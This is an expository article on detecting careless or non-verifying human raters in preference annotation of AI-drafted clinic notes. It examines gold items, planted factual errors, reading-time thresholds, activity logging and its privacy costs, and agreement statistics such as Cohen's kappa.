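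Among participants given real gold items, those who got both right scored 92.2 percent on the other seven pairs (about 6.5 correct), and those who missed at least one scored 81.1 percent (about 5.7 correct). For instructed items, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 percent. The gap was 11.1 percentage points for real gold items and 7.0 for instructed ones, and Liu and colleagues conclude that real gold items are better at identifying good raters.

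The evidence for that conclusion is thin. They report no significance test, and each set of 45 people is split into those who passed and those who failed. If the seven ordinary pairs were equally difficult, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps would be about 5 points even with the most favourable split, which is larger than the 4.1-point difference itself. The data suggest that people who fail real gold items do worse on similar work, but they don't show that instructed items are less useful.

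At least one of the instructed items also conflicted with the general instructions, which told participants to select the safer response. The prompt asked how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad, and the added sentence told participants to select the response that explained how. A participant who read everything could have been unsure which instruction to follow, and would have failed the check by choosing the safer response.

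More importantly for fluent fabrication, participants never had to check a fact. In one pair, the prompt asked for a businessman's home address. One response gave an address, while the other said that none was publicly available and gave an office address instead. The second is safer whether or not either address is real. Participants could do well throughout by noticing which response was more willing to help with something harmful, so the experiment provides little evidence about raters who read carefully but don't verify facts.

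### What certainty may leave out

Selecting the most certain pairs may also remove the items that a project would need to find non-verifying raters. This is an inference from how the ranking works, and Liu and colleagues did not test it. A pair ranks highly when the reward model gives the two responses very different scores, which is likely when one response is rude, dangerous or off topic. If two clinic notes are almost identical except that one contains the invented line about allergies, their scores will probably be close and the pair will rank low.

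The gold items at the top would then be easy ones. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), which analyses data from a crowdsourcing platform, found that good workers did significantly better than poor ones on relatively hard tasks, but that the two groups differed very little on relatively easy ones. The hard tasks in that study did not necessarily require workers to look anything up. Still, if careful raters and raters who don't verify both get nearly every gold item right, adding more items of the same kind won't separate them.

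The reward model can also assign high confidence to the wrong answer. Suppose it was trained on ratings from people who preferred polished writing, and it scores draft A much higher than draft B despite the invented line in A. The pair then becomes a candidate gold item with A as the presumed answer. Unless someone corrects it, the project will mark raters who didn't check the transcript as correct and careful raters as wrong. An expert who reviews the candidates by reading only the two drafts might well approve this one, because the error is visible only in the transcript.

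## What happens when raters meet planted factual errors?

A planted-error item is a gold item in which the project has inserted a factual error into one response. In the clinic-note project, the two drafts might be equally well written and differ only in the dose of a painkiller, which is wrong in one of them. A rater can tell which draft is right by opening the transcript, but a non-verifying rater has to guess, even after reading both drafts carefully, and so does no better than a random clicker on these items.

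### Building the item

The project first needs an accurate response to plant errors in, which can be surprisingly hard to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, needed accurate clinic notes to plant errors in so that they could test AI judges (language models that check the output of other models). They compared 98 notes by clinicians, from two public collections, with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their standard was strict, since a good clinician leaves out details that don't matter. Their company, Composo, also runs automated checks of this kind. But even one unnoticed error in the "accurate" draft could make the known answer wrong, so Fox and colleagues listed the facts in each transcript and corrected the note against the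 list before planting errors.

The next step is to change one fact that can be checked against the transcript, such as a dose, a date or a symptom. If the draft mentions the fact twice, the project has to change both mentions, or the draft will contradict itself and an attentive reader will spot the error without opening the transcript. Clinic notes often repeat facts. In the corrected notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32 percent of the facts appeared in more than one place.

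For *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), four medical students altered 244 real hospital notes by replacing a phrase with a similar but wrong one. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. This rule suited readers who had only the note to go on, but in a preference project it would let raters pass by reading closely without verifying anything.

The altered draft should match the original in length, tone and grammar, so that only the false fact distinguishes it. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) includes much of this in its prompts, which tell a language model how to plant errors in radiology reports. The prompts allow one error per sentence, of a specified type, and require the original formatting and a report that is still clinically plausible. An invented finding must suit the body part and the type of scan. Where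 an error adds or removes a whole line, an annotation project can even out the length with a trivial but accurate sentence.

If two drafts differ by a single word, raters can easily recognise the pair as a test and find the place to check by comparing them. Rewording the rest of one draft makes the pair look more natural, but each reworded sentence could introduce an unplanned error or a difference in style.

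Someone who doesn't know which draft contains the planted error should check both drafts against the transcript, line by line. Many attempts to plant an error fail. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from a note, a panel of AI models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. The researchers discarded the rest, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

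The reviewer should also confirm that the error matters. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors in radiology reports, all intended to be clinically significant. Four radiologists read the reports without knowing where the errors were, and graded 71 percent of the invented findings they noticed as insignificant. A rater who notices an insignificant error could reasonably still choose the flawed draft because it is clearer, and the project would wrongly count that choice as a failure.

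Written criteria make these judgements more consistent. Fox and colleagues had pairs of AI models grade how much each fact mattered. Agreement was 0.18 without a rubric and 0.66 with one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the test with the rubric also used different models and more facts.

Finally, to find the error, the rater needs the transcript, enough time to read it, and enough knowledge to understand it. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI-written summary of a simulated patient record said that a diabetes drug was being increased because the patient's condition was getting worse. A clinician who checked the full record found that the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the drug well, and that the repeat blood test had not yet taken place. The invented reason was medically sensible, so a reader who had only the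 summary would have had no cause to doubt it.

### Four errors in a clinic note

In another invented transcript, a doctor talks by phone with a woman who has a sore knee. The table lists four errors that a project could plant in the note, starting with the easiest to check.

| Planted error | What happens in the call | The flawed draft | How the rater can find the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | The doctor prescribes 15 mg of codeine | "Codeine 60 mg" | Search for the drug and compare the numbers |
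| Reversed negation | The patient mentions a past stomach ulcer | "No history of stomach ulcers" | Find the passage, which may use other words, and read it closely |
| Invented finding | Nobody examines the knee | "No swelling on examination" | Read the whole transcript to establish that no examination took place |
| Omission | The patient says she takes warfarin, a blood thinner | No mention of warfarin | List the important facts in the transcript and look for each one in the draft |

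The order is based on how much of the transcript the rater has to read, not on measurements of raters. A badly chosen dose can also be easier to catch than the table suggests. If the draft said "codeine 6,000 mg", anyone who knew the drug would notice without looking anything up, so the wrong number has to be one that a doctor might prescribe.

All four resemble real errors by AI scribes, the programs that draft notes from consultations. *Beyond human ears* lists examinations that never occurred, missing symptoms and wrongly recorded medications among the scribes' known failures. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial scribes they audited recorded a physical examination after a telephone call.

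The omission is easier to find when the rater sees two drafts side by side. The other draft mentions warfarin, so the rater can search the transcript for it and stop once they find it. An invented finding looks much the same at first, because one draft again contains a detail the other lacks, and the rater can only tell whether it belongs there by checking the transcript.

A project should therefore plant both inventions and omissions. If it plants only one kind, a rater can pass every time by always choosing the draft with fewer findings (for inventions) or more findings (for omissions). With five of each, either habit scores five out of ten.

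### An experiment with flawed answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, measured how much factual errors count against an answer when people choose between two. They took 40 questions that needed no specialist knowledge, such as how to deal with stress, and had the language model GPT-4 write 12 types of answer to each. Some answers were correct, some had one minor factual error, several minor errors or several major ones, and some were correct but had spelling or grammatical mistakes. GPT-4 wrote each of these six kinds at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

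The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while the major ones were false claims and bad advice. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. GPT-4 sometimes left out errors it was told to include, so Wu and Aji reviewed all the answers by hand and edited them where necessary.

Twelve types make 66 pairs, and showing each pair for 40 questions in both left–right orders required 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowd raters in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each rater had completed more than 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99 percent. They averaged 14 comparisons each, so each comparison had about one rater, and they could choose either answer or a tie. The interface made them wait 20 seconds before submitting, but reading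 two 100-word answers takes about 50 seconds.

Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons under the same instructions. Their expertise was in English, as each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They took about two minutes per comparison.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every answer type starts at 1000 and gains points when raters prefer it. If types A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected score of A against B is

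E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

A win counts as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0. After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (actual score − expected score). Because the result depends on the order of the comparisons, Wu and Aji repeated the calculation for 10,000 random orders.

| Type of answer | Crowd, about 100 words | Crowd, about 50 words | Experts, about 100 words | Experts, about 50 words |
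|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Among the longer answers, the crowd rated correct ones 66 points above those with several major errors, which the formula converts to an expected score of 0.59 for the correct answer. If the crowd called 30 percent of these pairs a tie, for instance, they would have preferred the correct answer 44 percent of the time and the wrong one 26 percent. Experts rated the correct answers 270 points higher, for an expected score of 0.83. For short answers, the expected scores were 0.55 for the crowd and 0.76 for the experts.

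Wu and Aji also point out that the crowd rated long answers with several major errors (1025) above short correct ones (970), while the experts ranked them the other way round. This result is harder to interpret because the two types of answer differ in length as well as accuracy. A rater who wanted more detail could have preferred the longer answer without being misled by its errors.

Changing one feature at a time is more informative. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points among the crowd and 133 among the experts. Adding several major errors without shortening the answer lowered its rating by 66 points among the crowd and 270 among the experts. The two groups preferred longer answers to a similar degree, but the experts penalized errors much more.

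Wu and Aji's separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language suggest that most of the crowd raters didn't notice the errors, or didn't read closely enough to notice them, rather than noticing them and not minding. On accuracy alone, the crowd gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major errors 955, an expected score of 0.51 for the correct answers. The experts gave short correct answers 1040 points and short answers with one minor error 898.

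The expert ratings are less precise than the crowd's. Each answer type appeared in about 33 expert comparisons, compared with 880 for the crowd, so by a rough calculation an expert rating could easily be off by 50 points. Sampling error can't explain the 270-point gap, but it could explain the 25 points that a long answer lost for one minor error. Ratings that start at 1000 also have less chance to spread out over 33 comparisons than over 880, so the experts' preference for correct answers may have been stronger than their ratings suggest.

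The experiment also does not isolate effort. The experts cost more to employ, had at least a master's degree and may have spent longer on each pair, and any of these could explain why they did better. Raters also had no source document, so they could only check an unfamiliar name by searching for it. This hardly explains missing "Floga", which an attentive reader should find odd at once. Because GPT-4 wrote each answer separately, the correct and incorrect versions differ in more than the errors, which makes them worse planted-error items than a single answer with one altered fact.

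The approval requirement is the most relevant part of the design for a project that screens raters, because these raters had excellent records yet as a group barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Approval means that earlier clients accepted the work, and clients who don't check facts will also approve raters who skip that step.

Crowd raters can do better when their only task is to judge whether statements are true. In *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of such judgements from non-experts and found that they often matched those of experts.

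### How many planted errors do doctors find?

Professional training does not guarantee that people will find planted errors. Fox and colleagues describe a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which primary-care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They found omissions at roughly the same rate as incorrect statements, which is some evidence that omissions are not the hardest type of error for human readers to find.

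AI judges, by contrast, did much worse on omissions when Fox and colleagues tested them. They gave each judge a flawed note and an accurate version of it. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission, where chance is 50 percent. A project that uses a language model to confirm its planted omissions should be wary of this. The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

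The two doctors who tested the texts for Ben Abacha and colleagues did better than the physicians in the simulation. Between them they judged 569 texts, about half of which contained an error. One doctor correctly judged whether a text contained an error 80 percent of the time, and the other 72 percent. These doctors knew they were looking for errors, whereas the physicians in the simulation were trying to answer patients, which may explain much of the difference. Preference raters are more like the physicians in the simulation, because their task is to choose a draft and checking facts is only part of it.

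A doctor could correctly say that a text contained an error without finding it. On the real hospital notes, one doctor gave the right verdict 76 percent of the time, but gave both the right verdict and the right sentence only 42 percent of the time. In about a third of the notes, this doctor correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong place. Similarly, a rater comparing two drafts could easily choose the accurate one for an irrelevant reason and still get full credit.

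Asking the rater to mark the sentence that contains the error would prevent most of this. If each of the two drafts has 20 sentences, a rater who clicks at random has a 1 in 40 chance of marking the correct sentence, compared with a 1 in 2 chance of choosing the correct draft. The question also has to appear on ordinary items, with an option to say that neither draft contains an error, or it will reveal which items are tests.

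Radiologists in the *RadMatch* study had to list every error they found, and they seldom reported errors that weren't there. Across 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they listed only three errors in total. But they missed some planted errors, at least in reports with three or more. They listed an average of 2.7 errors in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. A report with one planted error is closer to what a preference project would use, but those results are harder to interpret because *RadMatch* gives a combined average of 1.3 for reports with one or two errors.

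None of these researchers used planted errors to decide which raters to keep. Their figures show how often people find such errors, but not whether people who do badly on them also do badly on the rest of the work. Anyone running an annotation project needs to know this before excluding raters.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. Psychologists have repeatedly found this effect in visual search. For example, people who look for weapons in images of luggage miss a larger share of the weapons when few bags contain one.

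A simple model from signal detection theory shows how this can happen even if a rater's ability stays the same. Suppose each note gives the rater a certain level of suspicion, x. For accurate notes, x varies around 0, and for flawed notes around 2, in both cases following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The rater reports an error when x is above some threshold t. If a share π of the notes contain an error, the threshold that produces the most correct verdicts is

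t = 1 + ½ ln((1 − π)/π)

When half the notes contain an error, t is 1 and the rater catches 84 percent of the errors. When one note in ten does, t rises to about 2.1 and the rater catches 46 percent. At one in fifty, t is about 2.9 and the rater catches 17 percent. When errors are rare, a slightly odd sentence is usually a false alarm, so it is no longer a good reason to report an error.

Checking is also less rewarding when errors are rare. If it takes five minutes to check a note and one in fifty contains an error, a rater will need more than four hours, on average, to find each error. A rater who has found nothing all morning may well stop opening the transcripts.

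These effects make it hard to decide how many planted errors to use. If one pair in fifty contains a planted error, a rater has to complete 500 pairs to see ten of them, which takes 100 hours at twelve minutes a pair. If one in five does, the rater sees ten after 50 pairs, or 10 hours. But a rater who keeps finding errors will probably look harder, so the score may overstate how well that person works on a normal batch. The doctors who worked for Ben Abacha and colleagues saw errors in about half their texts, so their accuracy was probably higher than it would be in everyday work.

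Copying the natural error rate would avoid the problem, but that rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Beyond human ears* cites studies that put the rate of invented content in AI-written notes at about 1 to 3 percent, and adds that some researchers also count omissions and inconsistencies. *One note in three* (2026), which covers the same commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues discuss, found a verified failure in 28 to 97 percent of sampled notes, depending on the standard. A project can still estimate the rate for its own material by having an expert check a random sample using the raters' instructions.

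### What a wrong answer can mean

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. An author in a hurry may plant something absurd, or change a dose in one sentence and leave the correct dose in another, while a careful author may produce an error subtler than most of those the language model makes. Planted errors can also differ in type from natural ones. Fox and colleagues point out that complete omissions are unrepresentative, because real notes repeat themselves and part of a missing fact often survives elsewhere. Projects can reduce the mismatch by collecting errors that experts have found in real drafts and planting similar ones in other drafts.

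Raters may also miss an error because they lack the knowledge to recognize it. In one text that Ben Abacha and colleagues used, a young man collapses while pitching a baseball game, and the note gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The correct diagnosis is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. A rater without medical training could read the text carefully and still not notice. Even the two doctors found only 83 percent and 72 percent of the wrong diagnoses.

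High pass marks are therefore risky on hard items. A physician who notices 30 percent of planted errors, in line with the simulation by Biro and colleagues, and guesses on the other pairs would choose the accurate draft 65 percent of the time. That physician would have about a 26 percent chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, so a project with that pass mark would exclude most physicians who perform at this level. Before setting the pass mark, the project should try the items on people it knows have checked every line, and drop any item they often get wrong.

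Raters need much less expertise to catch errors they can check against the transcript than to catch wrong diagnoses. Anyone who can read the transcript can see that the doctor said 15 mg and the draft has 60. Raters still need some medical knowledge, since one who doesn't know that warfarin is a blood thinner may notice that the draft leaves it out and think the omission trivial.

When a rater misses a planted error, the project can show the same pair again, explain that one draft contains a factual error, and ask the rater to find it and copy the relevant passage from the transcript. A rater who still can't do this probably needs training, clearer instructions or different material. A rater who finds the error quickly had the necessary knowledge, but either didn't check the first time or stopped too soon. The second attempt doesn't show which, because anyone will search longer once they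 know there is an error.

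## What can time on task reveal?

Time on task is the time a rater spends on an item. Software can easily record it for every pair, whereas gold items test raters on only some of the pairs. A very short time can prove that a rater didn't read the material, but a rater can also spend a long time on an item without reading it.

The simplest measure of time on task runs from when the rater accepts an item to when they submit an answer, so it includes any time they spend on other things. Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, compared the times reported by Amazon Mechanical Turk with their own record of when people were working. On a task that took workers 73 seconds on average, the platform's time was off by an average of 21 seconds. The gap varied widely because a few workers left an accepted task open for a long time before starting.

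Software can instead count only the time when the item's window is active. This excludes most breaks, but it also excludes the time a careful rater spends reading a transcript in a separate window, unless the software times that window too.

### Reading time as a minimum

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300. These figures come from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combines 190 studies with 18,573 participants.

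Suppose each draft clinic note has 300 words and the transcript has 1,500. At 240 words a minute, reading both drafts takes 2.5 minutes and reading the transcript takes 6.25, for a total of 8.75 minutes. Someone who reads 300 words a minute needs 7 minutes, and someone who reads 175 needs 12. These figures don't include time for rereading or deciding between the drafts.

A project could set a floor of one minute per pair. This catches a random clicker who takes ten seconds, but it passes a rater who reads both drafts and never opens the transcript. (A forced delay, like the 20 seconds in Wu and Aji's experiment, makes any floor below it useless.)

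Raising the floor to 7 minutes, the time a fast reader needs to read everything, would flag the rater who reads only the drafts. It would also flag careful raters on items that don't require reading everything. If the drafts give different doses of codeine, a rater can search the transcript for "codeine" and see which dose is right in 20 seconds. The whole item then takes less than three minutes, hardly longer than it takes someone who checks nothing.

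| What the rater does | Time | One-minute floor | Seven-minute floor | Opens the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 10 seconds | Flagged | Flagged | No |
| Reads both drafts | 2.5 minutes | Passes | Flagged | No |
| Reads both drafts and looks up the dose | 2.8 minutes | Passes | Flagged | Yes |
| Reads both drafts and the whole transcript | 8.75 minutes | Passes | Passes | Yes |
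| Reads both drafts, then has lunch with the page open | 40 minutes | Passes | Passes | No |

The time floor should vary with transcript length. If the transcript and both drafts total W words, a floor based on a fast reader (300 words per minute) is W/300 minutes. With two drafts totaling 600 words, the floor is 4 minutes for a 600-word transcript and 12 minutes for a 3,000-word transcript.

However, an item's length is only a rough guide to the effort it needs. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* points out that when a task involves searching, nobody knows how much work an item needs until someone has done it. One 1,500-word transcript may contain five facts that belong in the note, and another may contain thirty. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2016) estimate the duration, the workers' reliability and the correct labels together from the data,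 so they don't have to choose a duration in advance.

### Comparing raters with each other

Another approach is to compare a rater's times with other raters' times. These times are skewed, because they can't fall below zero but a break can add hours. If five raters take 7, 8, 9, 10 and 96 minutes, the mean is 26 minutes, but the median of 9 minutes is closer to what most of them took.

Skew can also push a standard statistical cutoff, two standard deviations below the mean, below zero, where it can't flag anyone. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey about programming with AI, had a mean completion time of 11.9 minutes and a standard deviation of 7.3, which would put the cutoff at −2.7 minutes.

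Taking logarithms largely solves this, because half the usual time and twice the usual time are then equally far from the middle. The score for a time t becomes

z = (ln t − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of all the times. If the logarithms in that survey followed a normal distribution, a limit of z = −2 would correspond to a little over 3 minutes.

Many survey companies use a simpler rule. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, counted people as "speeders" if they finished in less than a third of the median time. Because this rule finds only people who are unusually fast, it can miss raters who skip the transcript if most others skip it too. In the clinic-note project, if most raters read everything and the median is 9 minutes, the limit is 3 minutes, which catches those who read only the drafts. If most raters skip the transcript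 and the median is 2.7 minutes, the limit falls to 54 seconds and catches only random clickers.

A project can also compare each rater with their own usual pace. A doctor who always takes about 60 percent of the median time for an item is probably just a fast reader, but a sudden drop to 15 percent shows that something has changed. Detecting such a drop requires a separate time for each item. Pei, Yang and colleagues warn in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing based on Fine-Grained Behavioral Features* (2021) that totals for a whole batch hide workers who begin carefully and then rush. Comparing raters with their own usual pace doesn't catch a rater who never opens the transcript, because that rater's pace stays steady.

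How to handle unusually long times depends on what the times are used for. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) timed people as they compared pairs of long responses, and excluded times more than 1.5 interquartile ranges from the median (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data). The average was 419 seconds for a plain comparison and 455 when annotators also marked passages they liked or disliked. Excluding breaks makes sense when estimating how long annotation takes. A project that is screening raters needs to keep those items and check whether the rater did any work on them.

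### How accurate are speed thresholds?

Fast answers are not always careless. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) looked at the fastest 5 percent of participants in each part of a survey. The main part contained two stories that each took about a minute to read and answer, and the fastest participants finished it in under 116 seconds. A third of them wrote an explanation or comment, as did more than half of the fastest participants in the other two parts. A comment doesn't prove careful reading, but people who are only clicking through seldom write one. A cutoff set at the fastest 5 percent flags that share of people even if everyone is careful.

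Some researchers therefore inspect fast answers before removing them. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) kept a record that software had flagged for speed, because the written answers were coherent and on topic. *Moral Distress, Mental Health, and Risk and Resilience Factors Among Military Personnel* flagged responses by combining very short times with unusual answer patterns, had a researcher check them by hand, and excluded nobody.

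A cautious time threshold wrongly flags fewer attentive raters but also catches fewer inattentive ones. *From Prompting to Verification* estimated from the structure of its questionnaire that an attentive person needed at least 4 minutes. Applying that limit didn't change which results were significant, but this is weak evidence that speed doesn't matter, because fewer than 5 percent of respondents finished in under 4 minutes.

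It is better to look for the response speed at which answers stop making sense. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* used short, repeated questionnaires that asked students how anxious and how relaxed they felt. The two answers should be negatively correlated, but the correlation was only −0.04 when students averaged a second or less per item. Only 44 of 33,626 questionnaires were that fast, and the median was 3.9 seconds per item. For tests with right answers, *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) set a separate rapid-guessing threshold for each question, then calculated the percentage of each student's answers that were not rapid guesses.

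An annotation project could similarly plot accuracy on gold items against time. On easy gold items, accuracy would probably rise above 50 percent as soon as raters had time to skim both drafts. On planted-error items, it should stay near 50 percent until they also had time to consult the transcript, so the thresholds for the two kinds of item would be very different.

To measure sensitivity, a project needs to know who was careless. *Careless responding detection revisited* instructed some respondents to answer carelessly, either throughout or for a third of the questionnaire, and then compared several detection methods, including average time per item. A project could likewise pay some raters to skip the transcript and see how many its threshold flags.

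Direct evidence from preference tasks is scarce. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares preference judgements with rubric scores, reports that its main result was similar across subsets with different annotation times. This doesn't show that quick judgements were as accurate as slow ones, because hurrying could make both methods worse by the same amount.

### Clicks, scrolling and pauses

Rzeszotarski and Kittur also tested whether the way people work predicts the quality of the result. Their software recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling, mouse movements, pauses and switches to other windows. With this data, they trained statistical models that predicted quality without using the answers.

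In one task, workers ticked the nouns in a list of 40 words and passed if they classified at least 80 percent of the words correctly. Of 185 submissions, 116 passed, so predicting a pass every time would have been right 63 percent of the time. A model that used clicks, boxes ticked and the gap between the two clocks was right 83 percent of the time. Because workers gave their answers by ticking boxes, Rzeszotarski and Kittur also tested a model that used only scrolling, mouse movement and the time gap, which was right 78 percent of the time.

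In another task, workers wrote keywords for images, and a model distinguished cheats from honest workers with 93 percent accuracy, using the time spent and the number of different characters typed. But only 17 of the 114 submissions came from cheats, so labeling every submission honest would have been 85 percent accurate.

The task most like preference annotation, in which workers read a passage and answered nine questions about it, gave the weakest result. The correlation between workers' predicted and actual scores was 0.26, so the predictions accounted for about 7 percent of the variation. Rzeszotarski and Kittur suggest that some of the useful signal came from people scrolling back to the passage to check their answers.

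Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, found smaller gains with 106 crowdworkers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Predicting that every judgement was correct would have been right 65.6 percent of the time. Their three behavioural models were right 68 to 69 percent of the time on workers excluded from the training data. A decision tree similar to Rzeszotarski and Kittur's from 2011 was right only 60.4 percent of the time, worse than the constant guess. Rzeszotarski and Kittur had allowed the same workers to appear in both training and test data, and only 21 people produced the 185 noun submissions, so their models may partly have learned to recognise individuals.

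An improvement of three percentage points can help a project decide how much weight to give each label, but it can't justify removing a rater. Goyal and colleagues gave less weight to labels that looked doubtful from the worker's behaviour and dropped the most doubtful ones. With the best setting, the combined labels were right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent for a simple majority vote.

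*Quality Management in Crowdsourcing using Gold Judges Behavior* (Kazai and Zitouni, 2016) used the behaviour of trained professional judges as a reference. Pei and colleagues report that this made predictions of worker quality more accurate. The clinic-note project could record several clinicians as they check drafts against transcripts and look for raters who work in a similar way. Goyal and colleagues note that recordings of experts at work may be harder to obtain than the experts' answers. Experts may also be a misleading standard, since a doctor can safely skim passages that a less experienced rater needs to read closely.

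### Recording whether the rater opened the source

The most useful record for finding raters who don't verify is probably whether they opened the transcript. If the interface keeps it behind a button, the software can log when the rater opened it, how long it stayed on screen, how far they scrolled and whether they searched it. A rater who never opened it can't have checked the allergy line, even if they spent 40 minutes on the item. The main exception is a rater who has already read the same transcript for an earlier pair.

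The record also helps explain a wrong answer on a planted-error item. A rater who missed the error without opening the transcript didn't check, while one who scrolled slowly through all of it may have overlooked the passage.

A rater can open a document without reading it. If the screen holds 400 words, a 1,500-word transcript fills about four screens, and a typical reader needs around 100 seconds for each full screen. A rater who scrolls to the end in five seconds hasn't read the transcript, and one who stays on the first screen for six minutes may have left the room. Even a plausible scrolling pattern doesn't show that the rater checked each claim in the draft against the transcript.

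Hiding the transcript behind a button gives a clearer record of checking, but it may discourage some raters from checking, because a transcript that is always visible beside the drafts is easier to consult. Neither Rzeszotarski and Kittur nor Goyal and colleagues tested such records on pairs that contained invented claims, so it is still only an inference that the records would help catch raters who don't verify claims.

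### Monitoring and privacy

Close monitoring collects much more data than a project needs for this purpose. *Behavior-Based Evaluation Of Crowd Worker Quality*, a Microsoft patent application by Kazai, Kim and colleagues (2015), describes a system that sends workers a behaviour logger together with the task. Rzeszotarski and Kittur warn that a logging script can send sensitive data without alerting the user. Their script recorded which keys people pressed, so they let workers decide at the end whether to upload the log.

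Raters have reason to object to activity logging even when the log contains no private text. Long pauses and slow scrolling can reveal a disability, a sick child or a second job, and someone who uses a screen reader may produce a very unusual record. Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, list privacy among the terms and conditions that affect workers' interest in a task, so intrusive monitoring may also drive away raters the project wants to keep.

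A project can limit the intrusion by telling raters what it records and by logging only activity on its own pages. It doesn't need keystrokes or mouse movements to find out whether someone opened a transcript. If logging is optional, some raters will refuse, and the project will have to judge their work in other ways.

Logs can also be missing for technical reasons. Across their three tasks, Rzeszotarski and Kittur had no usable log for 28 of 390 submissions, or about 7 percent. Some browsers didn't report what the worker did, and extensions that block scripts can prevent logging altogether. If a project treats a missing log as proof that the rater never opened the transcript, it will exclude some careful raters because of their browser settings.

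## What do agreement and repeated items reveal?

A project can measure agreement without activity logs or known answers by giving the same pairs to several raters and counting how often they choose the same draft. It can also show one rater the same pair twice and check whether the choice changes. Both methods work on pairs that have no right answer, which makes them attractive for preference annotation, but neither measures whether a choice is correct.

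### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. If two raters judge 100 pairs of draft clinic notes and choose the same draft in 80 of them, their agreement is 80 percent. But two people who click at random also agree about half the time, so 80 percent is only about 30 points above chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

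Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each chose each answer at their usual rate. If both choose the left-hand draft half the time, by chance they would both choose left in 25 percent of pairs and both choose right in another 25 percent, so pₑ is 0.5. With pₒ = 0.8, kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

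Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters, missing answers and ordered scales. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, so it doesn't drop sharply when nearly all the answers are the same.

The choice of statistic matters when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose raters mark whether a single clinic note contains an error. A careful rater marks 10 notes in 100, while another rater clicks "no error" every time without reading. They agree on 90 notes. Kappa is 0, because someone who always gives that answer would agree that often by chance, but AC1 is 0.89. Now take two people who both read the notes, mark 10 each, and have five of those in common. They also agree on 90 notes, with a kappa of 0.44 and an AC1 of 0.88. A project that relied on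 AC1 could not tell the rater who never reads from the two who do. (When raters choose between two shuffled drafts, left and right are about equally common, and the two statistics nearly coincide.)

Agreement on real preference pairs is often modest. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students compare 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. Two students judged each pair, and each could choose either response or neither. They gave the same answer for 59 percent of pairs and preferred opposite responses for 19 percent. Kappa, weighted to penalise opposite choices more heavily, was 0.40. The students had an hour of training, but the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

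When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the pairs on which the two students disagreed most, kappa rose to 0.64, and they concluded that the remaining data were of high quality. But removing the largest disagreements should raise kappa, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are right.

### Comparing a rater with the majority

To screen a rater, a project compares their answers with the majority answer among the other people who rated the same pairs. The rater's score is the share of pairs on which they match that majority. Excluding the rater's own answers from the majority matters in small groups. If three raters click at random, each matches the majority of all three 75 percent of the time, because their own vote helps decide it.

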